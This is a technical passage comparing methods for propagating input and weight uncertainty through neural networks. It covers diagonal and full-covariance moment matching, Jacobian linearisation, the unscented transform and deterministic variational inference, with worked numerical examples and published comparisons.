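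The two ReLU units from the previous section each have variance 0.341, and their covariance is 0.145. Their sum has variance 0.341 + 0.341 + 2 × 0.145 = 0.972, and their difference has variance 0.391. The diagonal estimate is 0.682 for both, because it uses only the squares of the weights, which don't preserve their signs.

Suppose the next layer averages 100 such units, and every pair has covariance 0.145. The true variance of the average is (0.341 + 99 × 0.145)/100 = 0.147, while the diagonal estimate is 0.341/100 = 0.0034, which is 43 times too small. Averaging removes only the variation that the units don't share, so with more units the true variance would level off at 0.145, while the diagonal estimate would keep falling towards zero.

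If all units have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the two sums combine into a simple rule:

true variance / diagonal estimate = 1 − ρ + ρ (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

The last fraction is 0 when the weights cancel and n when they are all equal. The correlation in the example is 0.43, so the diagonal estimate can be at most 1.74 times too large at any width, but it can be 43 times too small at width 100 and 427 times too small at width 1,000. (The limit on overestimates depends on ρ. If two units are identical, their difference has no variance at all, and any positive estimate is infinitely too large.)

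The rule also shows that even weak correlations can cause large errors. With 1,000 units, equal weights and a correlation of only 0.01, the true variance is about 11 times the diagonal estimate, even though correlations this weak would be barely visible in a plot of the correlation matrix.

### What a wrong variance costs

If the outputs are Gaussian and the predicted means are right, a variance ratio of r raises the expected NLL by the KL divergence given earlier, ½(ln r + 1/r − 1) nats, where a nat is the unit of NLL when the logarithm is natural. A nominal 95% interval extends 1.96√r true standard deviations to each side of the mean, which determines how often it contains the outcome. For the three outputs above, this gives:

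| Output | True variance | Diagonal estimate | Variance ratio | Excess NLL (nats) | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two units | 0.972 | 0.682 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 90% |
| Difference of two units | 0.391 | 0.682 | 1.74 | 0.06 | 99% |
| Average of 100 units | 0.147 | 0.0034 | 0.023 | 19.2 | 23% |

The errors for two units are tolerable in many applications, but the error for the average is not. Its excess of 19.2 nats means that the model typically assigns the outcome a probability density about 200 million times too low.

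Overstating the variance by the same factor would raise the loss far less. With the correct variance, the squared-error part of the Gaussian NLL averages ½. If the stated variance is 43 times too small, that part rises to 21.6, while the logarithmic part falls by only 1.9. If it is 43 times too large, the logarithmic part rises by 1.9 and the squared-error part falls by almost ½, so the loss rises by 1.4 nats overall. The asymmetry nearly disappears for small errors. A variance that is 10% off in either direction adds between 0.002 and 0.003 nats.

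Errors in opposite directions don't cancel in the NLL. Predicting twice the correct variance for an output raises its NLL by 0.10 nats, and predicting half raises it by 0.15. A network that makes both kinds of error therefore has a higher NLL even if its average variance ratio is close to 1.

### Copying networks and the decay of variance with depth

Kuang and Lin give an example in which diagonal propagation can underestimate the variance by an arbitrarily large factor. A single input X with mean 0 and variance 1 feeds m hidden units, each of which copies it. The output is the average of the m copies, so it equals X and has variance 1. Diagonal propagation treats the copies as independent and gives a variance of 1/m. With 1,000 hidden units, the predicted variance is 1,000 times too small. The error grows with width here, although moment matching usually becomes more accurate in wider networks.

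The error in this example grows with depth. Suppose each unit in the next two layers also averages all m units in the layer before it. Every unit still equals X, but the diagonal estimate of its variance is 1/m after one averaging step, 1/m² after two and 1/m³ after three. With ten units per layer, the estimate after four steps is one ten-thousandth of the true variance. Later layers cannot correct this, because each receives only the variances from the layer before it.

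Treating a layer's units as independent doesn't make the next layer's units independent either. If units k and l in the next layer have weights Wₖᵢ and Wₗᵢ, then even with independent inputs their covariance is

Cov(yₖ, yₗ) = Σᵢ WₖᵢWₗᵢ Var(zᵢ).

This is zero only if the positive and negative products cancel. Otherwise the layer creates new correlations, and diagonal propagation again discards them before the next layer.

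In *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024) call this result a "layer-wise decay of scales". They trained a five-layer network with Gaussian noise that entered at different depths, and propagated only variances from there on. The more layers the noise passed through, the larger its initial standard deviation had to be for the best accuracy. They attribute this to the decay, which left too little of a small initial standard deviation at the output to be useful in training.

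That experiment alone doesn't prove the decay is an error, since a network can actually reduce the noise in its input. *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (Postels, Ferroni and colleagues, 2019) describes one way this happens. With roughly symmetric weights, a ReLU sets the outputs of about half the units to zero, which removes their variance. Full-covariance propagation would show that loss too.

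In a five-layer network that Petersen and colleagues trained on the small Iris flower dataset, the output standard deviations computed without covariances were only 1 to 4% of the Monte Carlo values for small input noise, so the variances were between about 700 and 8,000 times too small. The first layer's variances were exact because the input noise was independent. If the four later layers contributed equally to the error, each made the variance too small by a factor of roughly five to nine, compared with a factor of 100 per layer in a copying network of the same width.

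Errors in the variance also cause errors in the mean. A ReLU unit whose pre-activation has mean zero and standard deviation σ has a mean output of 0.399σ. If the predicted variance is 43 times too small, the predicted mean output is 6.6 times too small, and later layers use this wrong mean as input. Wieczorek and colleagues, whose method is diagonal, name the diagonal and Gaussian assumptions as the main sources of the errors that build up with depth in their networks.

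### Random weights

Diagonal propagation has a reasonable justification in networks with random weights. If the weights have mean zero and are independent of each other and of the units' covariances, then wᵢwⱼ has mean zero for i ≠ j, so the deleted terms average to zero over random choices of weights. Shekhovtsov, Flach and Busta (2018) make a similar argument in *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks*. Random weight vectors are nearly orthogonal, so independent inputs lead to nearly uncorrelated units, which makes the diagonal approximation plausible at least at initialisation.

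For any one output, though, the deleted terms can still be large. If the units have equal variances, the ratio of the deleted sum to the remaining sum has a typical size of √2 times the root mean square correlation between units. For ReLU units with a correlation of 0.43, this is about 60%, regardless of the layer's width. But the errors are positive for some outputs and negative for others, so they partly average out in the following layer and don't produce the steady decay seen in the copying network.

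The typical correlation shrinks with width if the number of independent inputs also grows. Wu and colleagues (2026) note that in wide random networks of width n, the covariance between two different units is typically of order 1/√n, while the variances stay of order one. Suppose 100 independent inputs feed 100 ReLU units through random weights. The pre-activations have typical correlations of 0.1, which fall to about 0.07 after the ReLU. Ignoring these correlations typically makes the predicted variance of a random weighted sum of the units wrong by about 10%, which many users could accept.

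Correlations between units depend on the number of independent sources of noise, and widening a layer doesn't add any. If k independent inputs feed a much wider layer, the typical correlation between its pre-activations is at least about 1/√k. This lower bound is 0.5 for the four inputs of the Iris network and 1 for a single uncertain input.

Goulet, Nguyen and Amiri (2020), in *Tractable Approximate Gaussian Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, found this limit in a method that relies on diagonal covariances. They simulated random weights and found that two units in the same layer become nearly uncorrelated as the number of independent units feeding them grows. They argued from this that wide layers can ignore covariances, and their method did learn its weights well without them. But they also trained a network on x³ until its weights were effectively certain, then added noise with standard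 deviation 0.2 to its only input. The correct output standard deviation is approximately 0.2 times the function's slope. Full-covariance propagation matched it closely with one or two hidden layers, while diagonal propagation failed in both cases.

Training removes the guarantee that the deleted terms average to zero, because the trained weights depend on how the units vary together. If several units respond to the same useful feature, a later unit that detects this feature will tend to give them weights of the same sign, which makes the deleted terms positive. Training could also teach a unit to subtract shared noise, and then the diagonal estimate would be too large. Shekhovtsov and colleagues found mostly the first pattern when they sent input noise through trained convolutional networks. The estimated standard deviations dropped after the convolutions, which they attribute to inputs that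 are positively correlated on average.

### Convolutions

Postels and colleagues call the full covariance matrix "a necessity" for fully connected layers but consider the diagonal alone acceptable for convolutions with ReLUs. Each output of a convolution depends only on a small patch of the image, so distant outputs share no inputs and most of the covariance matrix stays close to zero.

Even if most entries of the covariance matrix are zero, the few that remain can matter, because the next layer may use those entries. A convolution combines neighbouring values, which are correlated because they come from overlapping patches. Suppose a filter averages each 3 × 3 patch of an image whose pixels have independent noise of variance 1. Away from the edges, each result is correlated with only 24 others, out of thousands. The variance after this first layer is 1/9, and the diagonal estimate is exact.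 After three such layers without nonlinear functions, the true variance is 0.037 and the diagonal estimate is 0.0014, which is 27 times too small. This is a harsh test, because real filters have weights of both signs.

### Fresh noise and independent weights

Correlations matter less when each layer adds its own independent noise, as dropout does by switching off units at random. This noise raises every unit's variance but not the covariances, so correlations fall. In a CIFAR-10 network, Shekhovtsov and colleagues found that ignoring correlations gave a final standard deviation that was 69% of the Monte Carlo value with dropout at every layer, compared with 7% when the only noise was in the input.

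Adding independent noise to each unit reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. If each of the 100 ReLU units in the earlier average gets noise of variance 1, about three times its own variance, the diagonal estimate of the average's variance is still 12 times too small.

The diagonal approximation is also exact in a case that Thompson and colleagues consider, a ReLU layer with a fixed input and uncertain weights that are independent across units. The randomness in each unit comes only from its own weights, so the activations are independent and their covariances are zero. A Bayesian network with one hidden layer, a fixed input, one output and fully independent weights therefore gets the same output variance from diagonal and full-covariance propagation. An experiment on such a network can't measure the error from ignoring correlations. With a second hidden layer, covariances appear because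 its units share random activations from the first.

### Large observation noise

When observation noise makes up most of a prediction's total variance, even a gross error in the propagated part barely changes the total.

Large observation noise makes an error in the model variance hard to detect from test data. In the average of 100 units, the true model variance is 0.147, but the diagonal estimate, which ignores correlations, is 0.0034. If the observation noise variance is 1.326, nine times the true model variance, the correct total variance is 1.473 and the predicted total is 1.329. The ratio of predicted to correct variance is then 0.90, the excess NLL is about 0.003 nats, and a nominal 95% interval contains 94% of outcomes, although the error in the model variance is the same as it was without the noise.

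Fitting the noise variance to data can hide the error further. Goulet and colleagues, for example, choose theirs by cross-validation on the regression benchmarks. A noise variance fitted this way can make up for the average variance lost in propagation, but a single constant can't restore the differences in variance between inputs.

Those differences matter most for inputs unlike the training data, where the weights are poorly determined and the model variance should grow. Suppose that for such an input the true model variance is ten times the observation noise, and the diagonal estimate is again 43 times too small. The excess NLL is then 2.9 nats, and the 95% interval contains the outcome only 49% of the time. A test set from the same source as the training data may contain few such inputs, so a model can have a good average NLL and still be badly overconfident on the inputs where a user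 most needs the uncertainty.

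## Linearising the network instead of matching moments

Linearisation saves compute without dropping correlations. It approximates the network as a linear map near the mean input, and the covariance rule in step 2 of the loop is exact for linear maps. The method therefore needs no activation formulas and works for any differentiable network, including one with softmax or max pooling. However, the network is only roughly linear, and only near the mean.

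### The Jacobian formula

The tangent to an activation function multiplies a small deviation by the slope at the mean. For ReLU, the slope is 1 if the mean pre-activation is positive and 0 if it is negative. With every activation function replaced by its tangent, a layer with weight matrix W becomes the matrix DW, where D holds the slopes on its diagonal. The product of these matrices over all layers is the Jacobian J, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Petersen and colleagues use this to compute the output covariance in three steps:

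1. Run the network f on the mean input μ and take f(μ) as the output mean.
2. Compute J at μ by automatic differentiation.
3. Compute the output covariance JΣJᵀ, where Σ is the input covariance.

J sums the signed effects of an input along every path through the network. JΣJᵀ therefore accounts for the correlations between hidden units without computing any hidden layer's covariance matrix. In the copying network of the previous section, J is 1, so the formula gives the correct variance at any width.

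One backward pass gives the row of J for one output, and one forward-mode pass gives the column for one input. Computing all of J therefore takes about as many network evaluations as there are inputs or outputs, whichever is fewer. A classifier with 3,072 inputs and ten outputs needs about ten, whereas full-covariance moment matching at width 1,000 takes roughly as much computation as a thousand. For a three-layer convolutional network, Petersen and colleagues measured 20.8 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10 with linearised covariances and 6.3 seconds without any propagation. For ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, the times were 251 and 9.9 seconds.

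Kuang and Lin say that the computation needed for linearisation, like that for moment matching, grows with the cube of the hidden width. This is true of code that carries a covariance matrix from layer to layer, but computing the network's Jacobian J first avoids the cubic growth.

### A unit just below zero

Suppose we add biases to the earlier two-unit example, so that y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1 and y₂ = x₁ − 0.1. The units now have means of 1 and −0.1, but their variances (2 and 1) and covariance (1) are unchanged. Each unit then passes through a ReLU, and the next layer takes the sum or the difference of the two activations.

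At the mean input the second unit is off, so its slope is 0 and linearisation gives its activation a mean and variance of zero. In fact the unit is on 46% of the time, and its activation has mean 0.351 and variance 0.302. Only the first unit is left in the linearised network, so the sum and the difference both get the variance of x₁ + x₂, which is 2. Moving the second unit's mean to +0.1 switches its slope to 1:

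| Mean of second unit | Output | Linearised variance | True variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | Sum | 2 | 2.37 |
| −0.1 | Difference | 2 | 0.80 |
| +0.1 | Sum | 5 | 2.57 |
| +0.1 | Difference | 1 | 0.75 |

The true variances barely change, but the linearised variance of the sum jumps from 2 to 5. Moment matching gives the true values here because the network has only one hidden layer. In a wide layer the linearisation errors partly cancel, since units just below zero contribute too little variance and units just above zero contribute too much.

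If the inputs had a standard deviation of 0.01, a mean of −0.1 would be ten standard deviations below zero, so the unit would almost never switch on and linearisation would be right. In *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, Adams and Venturi (2026) state that linearisation is exact for leaky ReLU under any perturbation that doesn't push a unit across zero. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, but the same condition holds for ordinary ReLU.

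### The best Gaussian for one ReLU

Petersen and colleagues prove that linearisation gives the best Gaussian approximation, in total variation distance, to the output of a single ReLU unit with a Gaussian pre-activation. If the pre-activation has mean μ and variance σ², the tangent to the ReLU at μ gives N(μ, σ²) when μ ≥ 0 and a point mass at zero when μ < 0.

The proof is short. Let p₀ be the probability that the ReLU outputs exactly zero. A Gaussian with positive variance assigns no probability to any single point, so its distance from the true distribution is at least p₀. If μ > 0, the Gaussian N(μ, σ²) reaches this minimum, because it matches the true density everywhere above zero. The point mass at zero has distance 1 − p₀, which is smaller than p₀ when μ < 0. (At μ = 0 both have distance ½.)

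For the unit with mean −0.1 and variance 1, p₀ is 0.54, so the point mass has distance 0.46. The Gaussian with the correct mean and variance has distance 0.58, which makes it the worse approximation by this measure.

The theorem doesn't extend to a layer of such units. Suppose the next layer averages 100 independent units of this kind. The average has mean 0.351 and standard deviation 0.055, and the chance that all 100 activations are zero is about 10⁻²⁷. Linearisation predicts an average of exactly zero, with no uncertainty, while moment matching gets the mean and variance right. Each point mass was the best choice for its own unit, but the mean and variance of the average depend on the means and variances of the units.

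The theorem also covers Cauchy distributions, which moment matching can't propagate because their tails are so heavy that they have no mean or variance. Because linearisation can propagate them, it is an option for inputs with occasional extreme errors.

### Whether the mean should move

Linearisation leaves the output mean at f(μ), the network's ordinary prediction, while moment matching replaces it with an estimate of the average prediction over the noisy inputs. Petersen and colleagues argue that this shift in the mean leads to poor predictions in networks trained without it, and that linearisation suits pre-trained networks better.

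A test with ResNet-18 on 500 CIFAR-10 images compared each method's predicted class probabilities under input noise with the results of 5,000 noisy runs. At a noise standard deviation of 0.01, the average total variation error was 0.021 for diagonal moment matching and 0.003 for diagonal linearisation. At 0.1, moment matching was slightly better, with 0.044 against 0.049. The moment-matching error was almost the same at 0.01 as at 0.05, although a shift caused by noise should shrink with the noise. Something else probably contributed to the error, such as dropped correlations or the linearised max pooling used in both methods. The test didn't include moment matching with full covariances, which was too computationally demanding.

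The shift is real. In the example with a mean of −0.1, the sum is 1 at the mean input, but its average is 1.55. Pre-training does not change this, because the average output is determined once the network and the noise are fixed.

The right mean to report depends on the application. A Bayesian network's prediction is by definition an average over plausible weights, so it should include the shift. A user who wants an error bar around the ordinary prediction can keep f(μ) and add the squared shift to the variance. For the sum, this gives a mean squared deviation from f(μ) of 2.37 + 0.30 = 2.67.

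### How the error grows with the input spread

Kuang and Lin compare the methods as the input spread shrinks. Suppose the input's standard deviations are proportional to a small number ε. If the network is smooth, the true mean of output i is

fᵢ(μ) + ½ tr(HᵢΣ) + terms of order ε⁴,

where Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of that output. Linearisation leaves out the curvature term, so its error is generally of order ε². Moment matching for a single layer has the exact mean and covariance, and only the non-Gaussian shape is left as an error, of order ε⁴. Halving the input spread therefore cuts the error by a factor of 4 for linearisation and 16 for moment matching.

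These orders are for a smooth distance, defined as the largest difference between two distributions' averages of a test function whose first four derivatives are at most 1. If the distributions have the same mean and covariance, the constant, linear and quadratic terms of the function's Taylor expansion have the same averages under both. The cubic term is of order ε⁴ because a nearly linear map of a Gaussian is only slightly skewed, and the remainder is also of order ε⁴.

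A second theorem extends the result to deep networks. Each layer adds an error of order ε⁴, and later layers amplify it by at most a constant factor that depends on their weights. These factors multiply, so the bound can be loose in a deep network even though it is still of order ε⁴.

Both theorems require activation functions with bounded derivatives up to the fourth order. GELU, probit and sine meet this condition, but ReLU does not. For a ReLU unit whose input has mean zero, linearisation gives an output mean of zero instead of 0.399σ, an error of order ε. The error is negligible when the input mean is many standard deviations from zero.

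The expansion also gives a way to correct the output means of a smooth network with little computation, by adding ½ tr(HᵢΣ) to each one. The linearised covariance is already correct up to terms of order ε⁴, so the corrected method has the same order of error as moment matching. The correction is zero for ReLU networks, because their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

For larger spreads, Kuang and Lin give a counterexample with a single sine unit, Y = sin X, where X has mean 0 and variance σ². The slope at zero is 1, so the linearised variance is σ². The true variance is (1 − e^(−2σ²))/2, which can't exceed ½:

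| Input variance | True output variance | Linearised variance | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.432 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 100 | 200 |

Linearisation can also underestimate the variance. If X has mean π/2 and variance 1, the slope of sin X at the mean is zero, so linearisation gives an output variance of zero, although the true value is 0.20.

### The unscented transform

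The unscented transform avoids derivatives by running the network on chosen inputs called sigma points. An n-dimensional input needs 2n + 1 of them. One is the mean, and the rest lie in pairs on opposite sides of it, along n directions taken from a square root of Σ. The weighted mean and covariance of the sigma points match those of the input, and applying the same weights to the network's outputs gives the output mean and covariance. Each point passes through the whole network, so correlations between hidden units need no special treatment.

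The method needs no derivatives, so it works on a model that the user can only query. But its cost grows with the number of inputs, and the 3,072-input classifier would need 6,145 runs. It can also miss what happens between the points. If X has mean 0 and variance 1 and the points are −1, 0 and 1, the function sin(πX) is zero at all three, so the transform reports zero variance. The true variance is ½. (Kuang and Lin give this counterexample for points at any distance.)

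How far the points are from the mean matters a great deal. Kuang and Lin test two versions, each named after the year it was published. With three inputs, Unscented'95 puts the points 1.7 standard deviations from the mean, and Unscented'02, with widely used default settings, puts them 0.0017 standard deviations away. Unscented'02 in effect measures slopes and curvatures at the mean and extrapolates them over the whole input distribution.

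The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) includes an example that compares three ways of passing one uncertain input through a Gaussian process, a smooth curve with its own uncertainty, fitted here to 15 data points. Sigma points gave about the same variance as exact moment matching, while linearisation clearly overestimated it. None of the three could represent the two peaks of the true output distribution.

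### Tests on random networks

Kuang and Lin compared the methods on 36 networks with three inputs and one output, with either five hidden layers of 400 units or twenty of 100. Twenty networks had random weights, and the other sixteen were trained to fit ten random data points. The input variance was 0.01, 1 or 100. They divided each method's KL divergence from the Monte Carlo result by the divergence for exact moment matching.

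At the largest input variance, the median ratio was about 33 for Unscented'95, 340 for linearisation and 2,000 for Unscented'02. At the smallest input variance, moment matching had a lower KL divergence than linearisation in all 32 networks where linearisation gave a finite result. The four networks where it did not are probably those with Heaviside units, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so linearisation gives zero variance.

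A ratio of 340 doesn't mean that the variance is wrong by a factor of 340. At small variance, a method can also lose every comparison with an error too small to matter. For the sine unit with input variance 0.01, the KL divergence for linearisation is only 0.000025. The large-variance tests are also extreme, because they used inputs with a standard deviation of 10 on networks trained on inputs with a standard deviation of about 1.

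Linearisation can tolerate more input noise when the network approximates a smooth function. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (2025) tested it on leaky-ReLU networks trained to approximate integro-differential operators, which map one function to another. The predicted means, variances and densities stayed accurate even for large input perturbations. Accuracy depends on how much the network's slope changes over the range of likely inputs, which the input variance alone doesn't determine.

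### Why the comparisons disagree

Petersen and colleagues reach nearly the opposite verdict from Kuang and Lin, partly because they use another distance. They compared linearisation with the approximate moment matching of Wu and colleagues, both with full covariances, on ReLU networks trained on the Iris data. They also fitted a Gaussian to the outputs of 1,000 Monte Carlo runs. For networks with four ReLU layers, the overlap with the true output distribution (1 minus the total variation distance) was:

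| Input standard deviation | Linearisation | Approximate moment matching | Gaussian fitted to 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.979 | 0.972 | 0.954 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.852 | 0.793 |
| 10 | 0.759 | 0.704 | 0.708 |

In the last column, the fitted Gaussian overlaps less with the true distribution than the linearised one does in every row, even though its moments are nearly correct. Total variation can be low when a Gaussian fits well where most of the probability lies, even if its mean and variance are wrong, so it is a poor test of whether a method computes moments accurately. KL divergence from a Gaussian with the Monte Carlo moments has the opposite bias, because it ignores the shape of the true distribution.

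On the same networks, the ranking of the two methods changes when they are compared by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. At an input standard deviation of 1, the distance is 6.62 for linearisation and 6.41 for moment matching, so moment matching is slightly better. This gap and the gap in overlap are both smaller than the variation between networks and inputs.

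The choice of distance doesn't fully explain why the studies disagree. At an input standard deviation of 1,000, the output standard deviations were 2.6 to 2.9 times too large with linearisation and 2.6 to 3 times too small with moment matching. KL divergence penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, so on these variances alone it would also favour linearisation. Two other differences between the studies probably matter. Petersen and colleagues used an approximate covariance formula, whose printed version contains the errors described earlier, while Kuang and Lin used exact formulas. Also, only eight of Kuang and Lin's 36 networks used ReLU, so their medians mostly describe other activation functions.

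The disagreement matters little in practice when the input spread is small. With an input standard deviation of 0.1, both methods gave output standard deviations within 1% of the Monte Carlo values on the Iris networks.

Even a small spread can grow if a network's output becomes its next input. Kuang and Lin (2025), in *Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models*, tracked the Lorenz system, a chaotic three-variable model of atmospheric convection, from noisy measurements of one variable. A sine network predicted the state one time unit ahead, roughly a full orbit. The 95% confidence regions contained the true state 97.9% of the time with moment matching, 53.5% with Unscented'95 and 6.1% with linearisation. Earlier studies used time steps of 0.001 to 0.01, and Kuang and Lin don't dispute that linearised and unscented filters suit problems with such short steps.

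Adams and Venturi had similar trouble with long forecasts. When they carried a single linearised Gaussian forward, its variance grew rapidly until the predictions became unstable. They replaced it with a set of small Gaussians. At intervals, they drew a point from each Gaussian, made it the new mean and reset the covariance to zero. This keeps each linearisation local, but the interval needs tuning. If it is too long, the Gaussians spread beyond the region where the linearisation is accurate, and if it is too short, the estimated uncertainty is too small.

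### Choosing between them

Linearisation is the best first choice for a trained network with small input noise and few inputs or outputs. It takes a few lines of code and handles layers that have no moment formulas, including the softmax in transformers. A simple check is to recompute JΣJᵀ at a few inputs drawn from the assumed input distribution. If the variances change by more than the user can tolerate, the linearisation at the mean isn't accurate enough.

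Moment matching is worth the extra computation when the noise regularly switches units on and off or spans a visible bend in the activation functions, when the average prediction matters, or when the network's outputs feed back into it. Networks of Heaviside units need it at any noise level. The unscented transform suits models that have only a few inputs and whose derivatives are unavailable, preferably with widely spaced sigma points. With thousands of inputs, ordinary Monte Carlo usually takes less computation.

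## Adding uncertainty in the weights

The methods so far pass an uncertain input through fixed weights. In a Bayesian neural network the weights are random too, so the affine step of the loop multiplies two random quantities and needs extra terms. These are easy to compute as long as the network uses each weight only once. Recurrent networks and step-by-step image generators use the same weights many times, so their intermediate results depend on the weights that later multiply them. A method that ignores this dependence can lose nearly all of the variance.

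### The covariance of a layer with random weights

A unit in the next layer has the pre-activation yₖ = Σᵢ Wₖᵢzᵢ + bₖ, where the zᵢ are the activations of the layer before it. Wu and colleagues assume that the activations, weights and biases are independent of each other. The mean of yₖ is then Σᵢ E[Wₖᵢ]E[zᵢ] + E[bₖ].

The covariance of two units k and l involves averages of products such as WₖᵢzᵢWₗⱼzⱼ. Independence splits each of them into E[WₖᵢWₗⱼ]E[zᵢzⱼ]. Replacing E[WₖᵢWₗⱼ] by Cov(Wₖᵢ, Wₗⱼ) + E[Wₖᵢ]E[Wₗⱼ] and subtracting the product of the means gives

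Cov(yₖ, yₗ) = Σᵢⱼ E[zᵢzⱼ] Cov(Wₖᵢ, Wₗⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ E[Wₖᵢ] Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ) E[Wₗⱼ] + Cov(bₖ, bₗ).

The first sum comes from uncertainty in the weights, the middle sum is WΣWᵀ computed with the mean weights, and the last term comes from uncertainty in the biases. Because the first sum contains E[zᵢzⱼ] instead of Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ), weight uncertainty reaches the output even if the activations are known exactly. For example, an activation fixed at 3, multiplied by a weight with variance 0.1, adds 3² × 0.1 = 0.9 to the output variance. A ReLU unit that always outputs zero adds nothing, however uncertain its outgoing weights are.

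*Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* includes one more term, Σᵢ E[zᵢ](Cov(Wₖᵢ, bₗ) + Cov(Wₗᵢ, bₖ)), for posteriors in which weights and biases are correlated. Such correlations are common because a change in a bias can partly offset a change in a weight.

The full formula is rarely practical to compute. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so their covariance matrix has a trillion entries. Wu and colleagues therefore use a posterior in which all weights are independent.

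### Independent weights, correlated units

If the weights are independent, Cov(Wₖᵢ, Wₗⱼ) is zero unless Wₖᵢ and Wₗⱼ are the same weight. The weight term then adds Σᵢ E[zᵢ²]Var(Wₖᵢ) to the variance of unit k and nothing to the covariance between different units.

If the input is fixed, covariances therefore first appear in the second hidden layer. Suppose the first has two units whose pre-activations are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. After the ReLU, each activation has variance 0.341 and a mean square of 0.5. Two units in the next layer have mean weights of (1, 1) and (1, 0), and every weight has variance 0.1. Their variances are

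2 × 0.341 + 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.782 and 0.341 + 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.441.

Both units receive the first activation, which gives them a covariance of 0.341 and a correlation of 0.58. If the weights in this second layer were known exactly, the correlation would be 0.71. Weight uncertainty therefore weakens correlations the same way dropout noise does, but it doesn't prevent them.

A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so any two outputs of that filter depend on the same weights. Even if the weights within the filter are independent, their uncertainty adds Σᵢ E[zₚ₊ᵢ z_q₊ᵢ]Var(wᵢ) to the covariance between the outputs at positions p and q. Code that adds weight uncertainty only to the diagonal of the covariance matrix omits this term, and the variance computed for a later layer that averages over positions will then be too small.

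The formula also assumes that a layer's weights are independent of the activations entering it. In a feed-forward network those activations depend only on earlier layers, so the assumption holds whenever the posterior treats different layers as independent. Wu and colleagues include this among the approximations they tested by comparison with Monte Carlo.

### Training without sampling

Wu and colleagues developed these formulas for variational inference, which turns the search for a weight posterior into an optimisation problem. The user chooses a family of simple distributions q, here Gaussians with independent weights. Training then adjusts the mean and variance of every weight to maximise

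E_q[log p(y | x, w)] − KL(q ‖ prior).

The expectation rewards weights that explain the data, and the KL divergence penalises moving far from the prior. With Gaussians, the KL divergence has a simple formula, but the expectation is an average over the possible values of every weight in the network. The usual approach is to estimate it from a few random draws of the weights at each training step, which makes the gradients noisy.

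Deterministic variational inference avoids the draws. The likelihood depends on the weights only through the network's final outputs, so an average over all the weights equals an average over those outputs. Regression with learned noise needs just two of them, the predicted value m and the logarithm ℓ of the noise variance. Propagation gives their means m̄ and ℓ̄, their variances Vₘ and V_ℓ, and their covariance c. If they are Gaussian, the expectation is

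−½ [ ln 2π + ℓ̄ + (Vₘ + (y − m̄ + c)²) / exp(ℓ̄ − V_ℓ/2) ].

A deep learning framework can differentiate this expression with respect to every weight mean and variance. The expression includes the covariance c because the network may tend to predict high values and high noise together.

For a new input, the predictive variance is

Vₘ + exp(ℓ̄ + V_ℓ/2),

where Vₘ is the uncertainty due to the weights and the exponential is the average noise variance. The sign in front of V_ℓ/2 differs between the two formulas because training averages one over the noise variance, while prediction averages the noise variance itself. With ℓ̄ = 0 and V_ℓ = 0.5, the exponentials are 0.78 in training and 1.28 in prediction, so swapping them would be a costly bug. The prediction is also reported as a Gaussian, although a mixture of Gaussians with different noise levels has heavier tails.

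The prior matters too. Wu and colleagues found that results were sensitive to its variance, so they compute one variance per layer from the current posterior:

s = (Σᵢ E[wᵢ²] + 2β) / (n + 2α + 2),

where n is the number of weights in the layer and α = 1 and β = 10 are the parameters of a broad distribution over s. In a large layer, s is close to the mean square of the weights. They warn against taking this further. If every weight had its own fitted prior mean and variance, the KL penalty would always be zero and training would reduce to maximum likelihood.

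They compared the method with ordinary variational inference, using ten draws per step, on nine regression datasets. The networks had one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units. The deterministic method had the better test log-likelihood on seven datasets, tied on one and was 0.01 nats worse on one. Its largest gain was 0.35 nats, and on five of the seven it was 0.05 or less. Replacing constant noise with learned noise made a bigger difference on every dataset, up to 1.08 nats. The comparison also wasn't matched for computation, since propagating the full covariance through a layer took about as long as 300 draws. (The diagonal version took about as long as a single draw and kept most of the gain.)

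### One draw of the weights, used many times

The assumption that weights and activations are independent fails when a network is applied repeatedly. The simplest example is a single number x that starts at 0 and follows the rule

x ← x + θ/T,

repeated T times. The weight θ is uncertain, with variance s², but it has the same value at every step. After T steps x equals θ, so its variance is s² for any T.

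If we now treat θ as independent of x at each step, each step adds a variance of s²/T², and the T steps add up to s²/T. This predicted variance is too small by a factor of T, so with 1,000 steps it is 1,000 times too small.

The missing term is the state–weight cross-covariance, Cov(x, θ). After i steps, x = iθ/T, so this covariance is i·s²/T. The correct update adds 2Cov(x, θ)/T + s²/T² to the variance at each step. With 100 steps, the cross-covariance accounts for 99% of the final variance. The arithmetic is the same as in the copying network, with repeated steps in place of duplicate units. But here the state is a single number, so there are no covariances between units to omit, and full-covariance propagation of the state gives the same wrong answer.

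Whether s² or s²/T is right depends on what the randomness represents. *Sampling-Free Probabilistic Deep State-Space Models* (Look et al., 2023) distinguishes local weights, which the model redraws at each step, from global weights, which it draws once and keeps. Local weights suit disturbances that are new at each step. A weight posterior describes uncertainty about one fixed set of trained weights, so it should use global weights.

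For global weights, Look and colleagues join the state and the weights into one long vector and propagate their joint Gaussian through every layer. A linear layer now multiplies correlated Gaussians. For a single weight w and state x with covariance c, the product has

E[wx] = μ_w μ_x + c

Var(wx) = μ_w²σ_x² + μ_x²σ_w² + σ_w²σ_x² + 2μ_w μ_x c + c².

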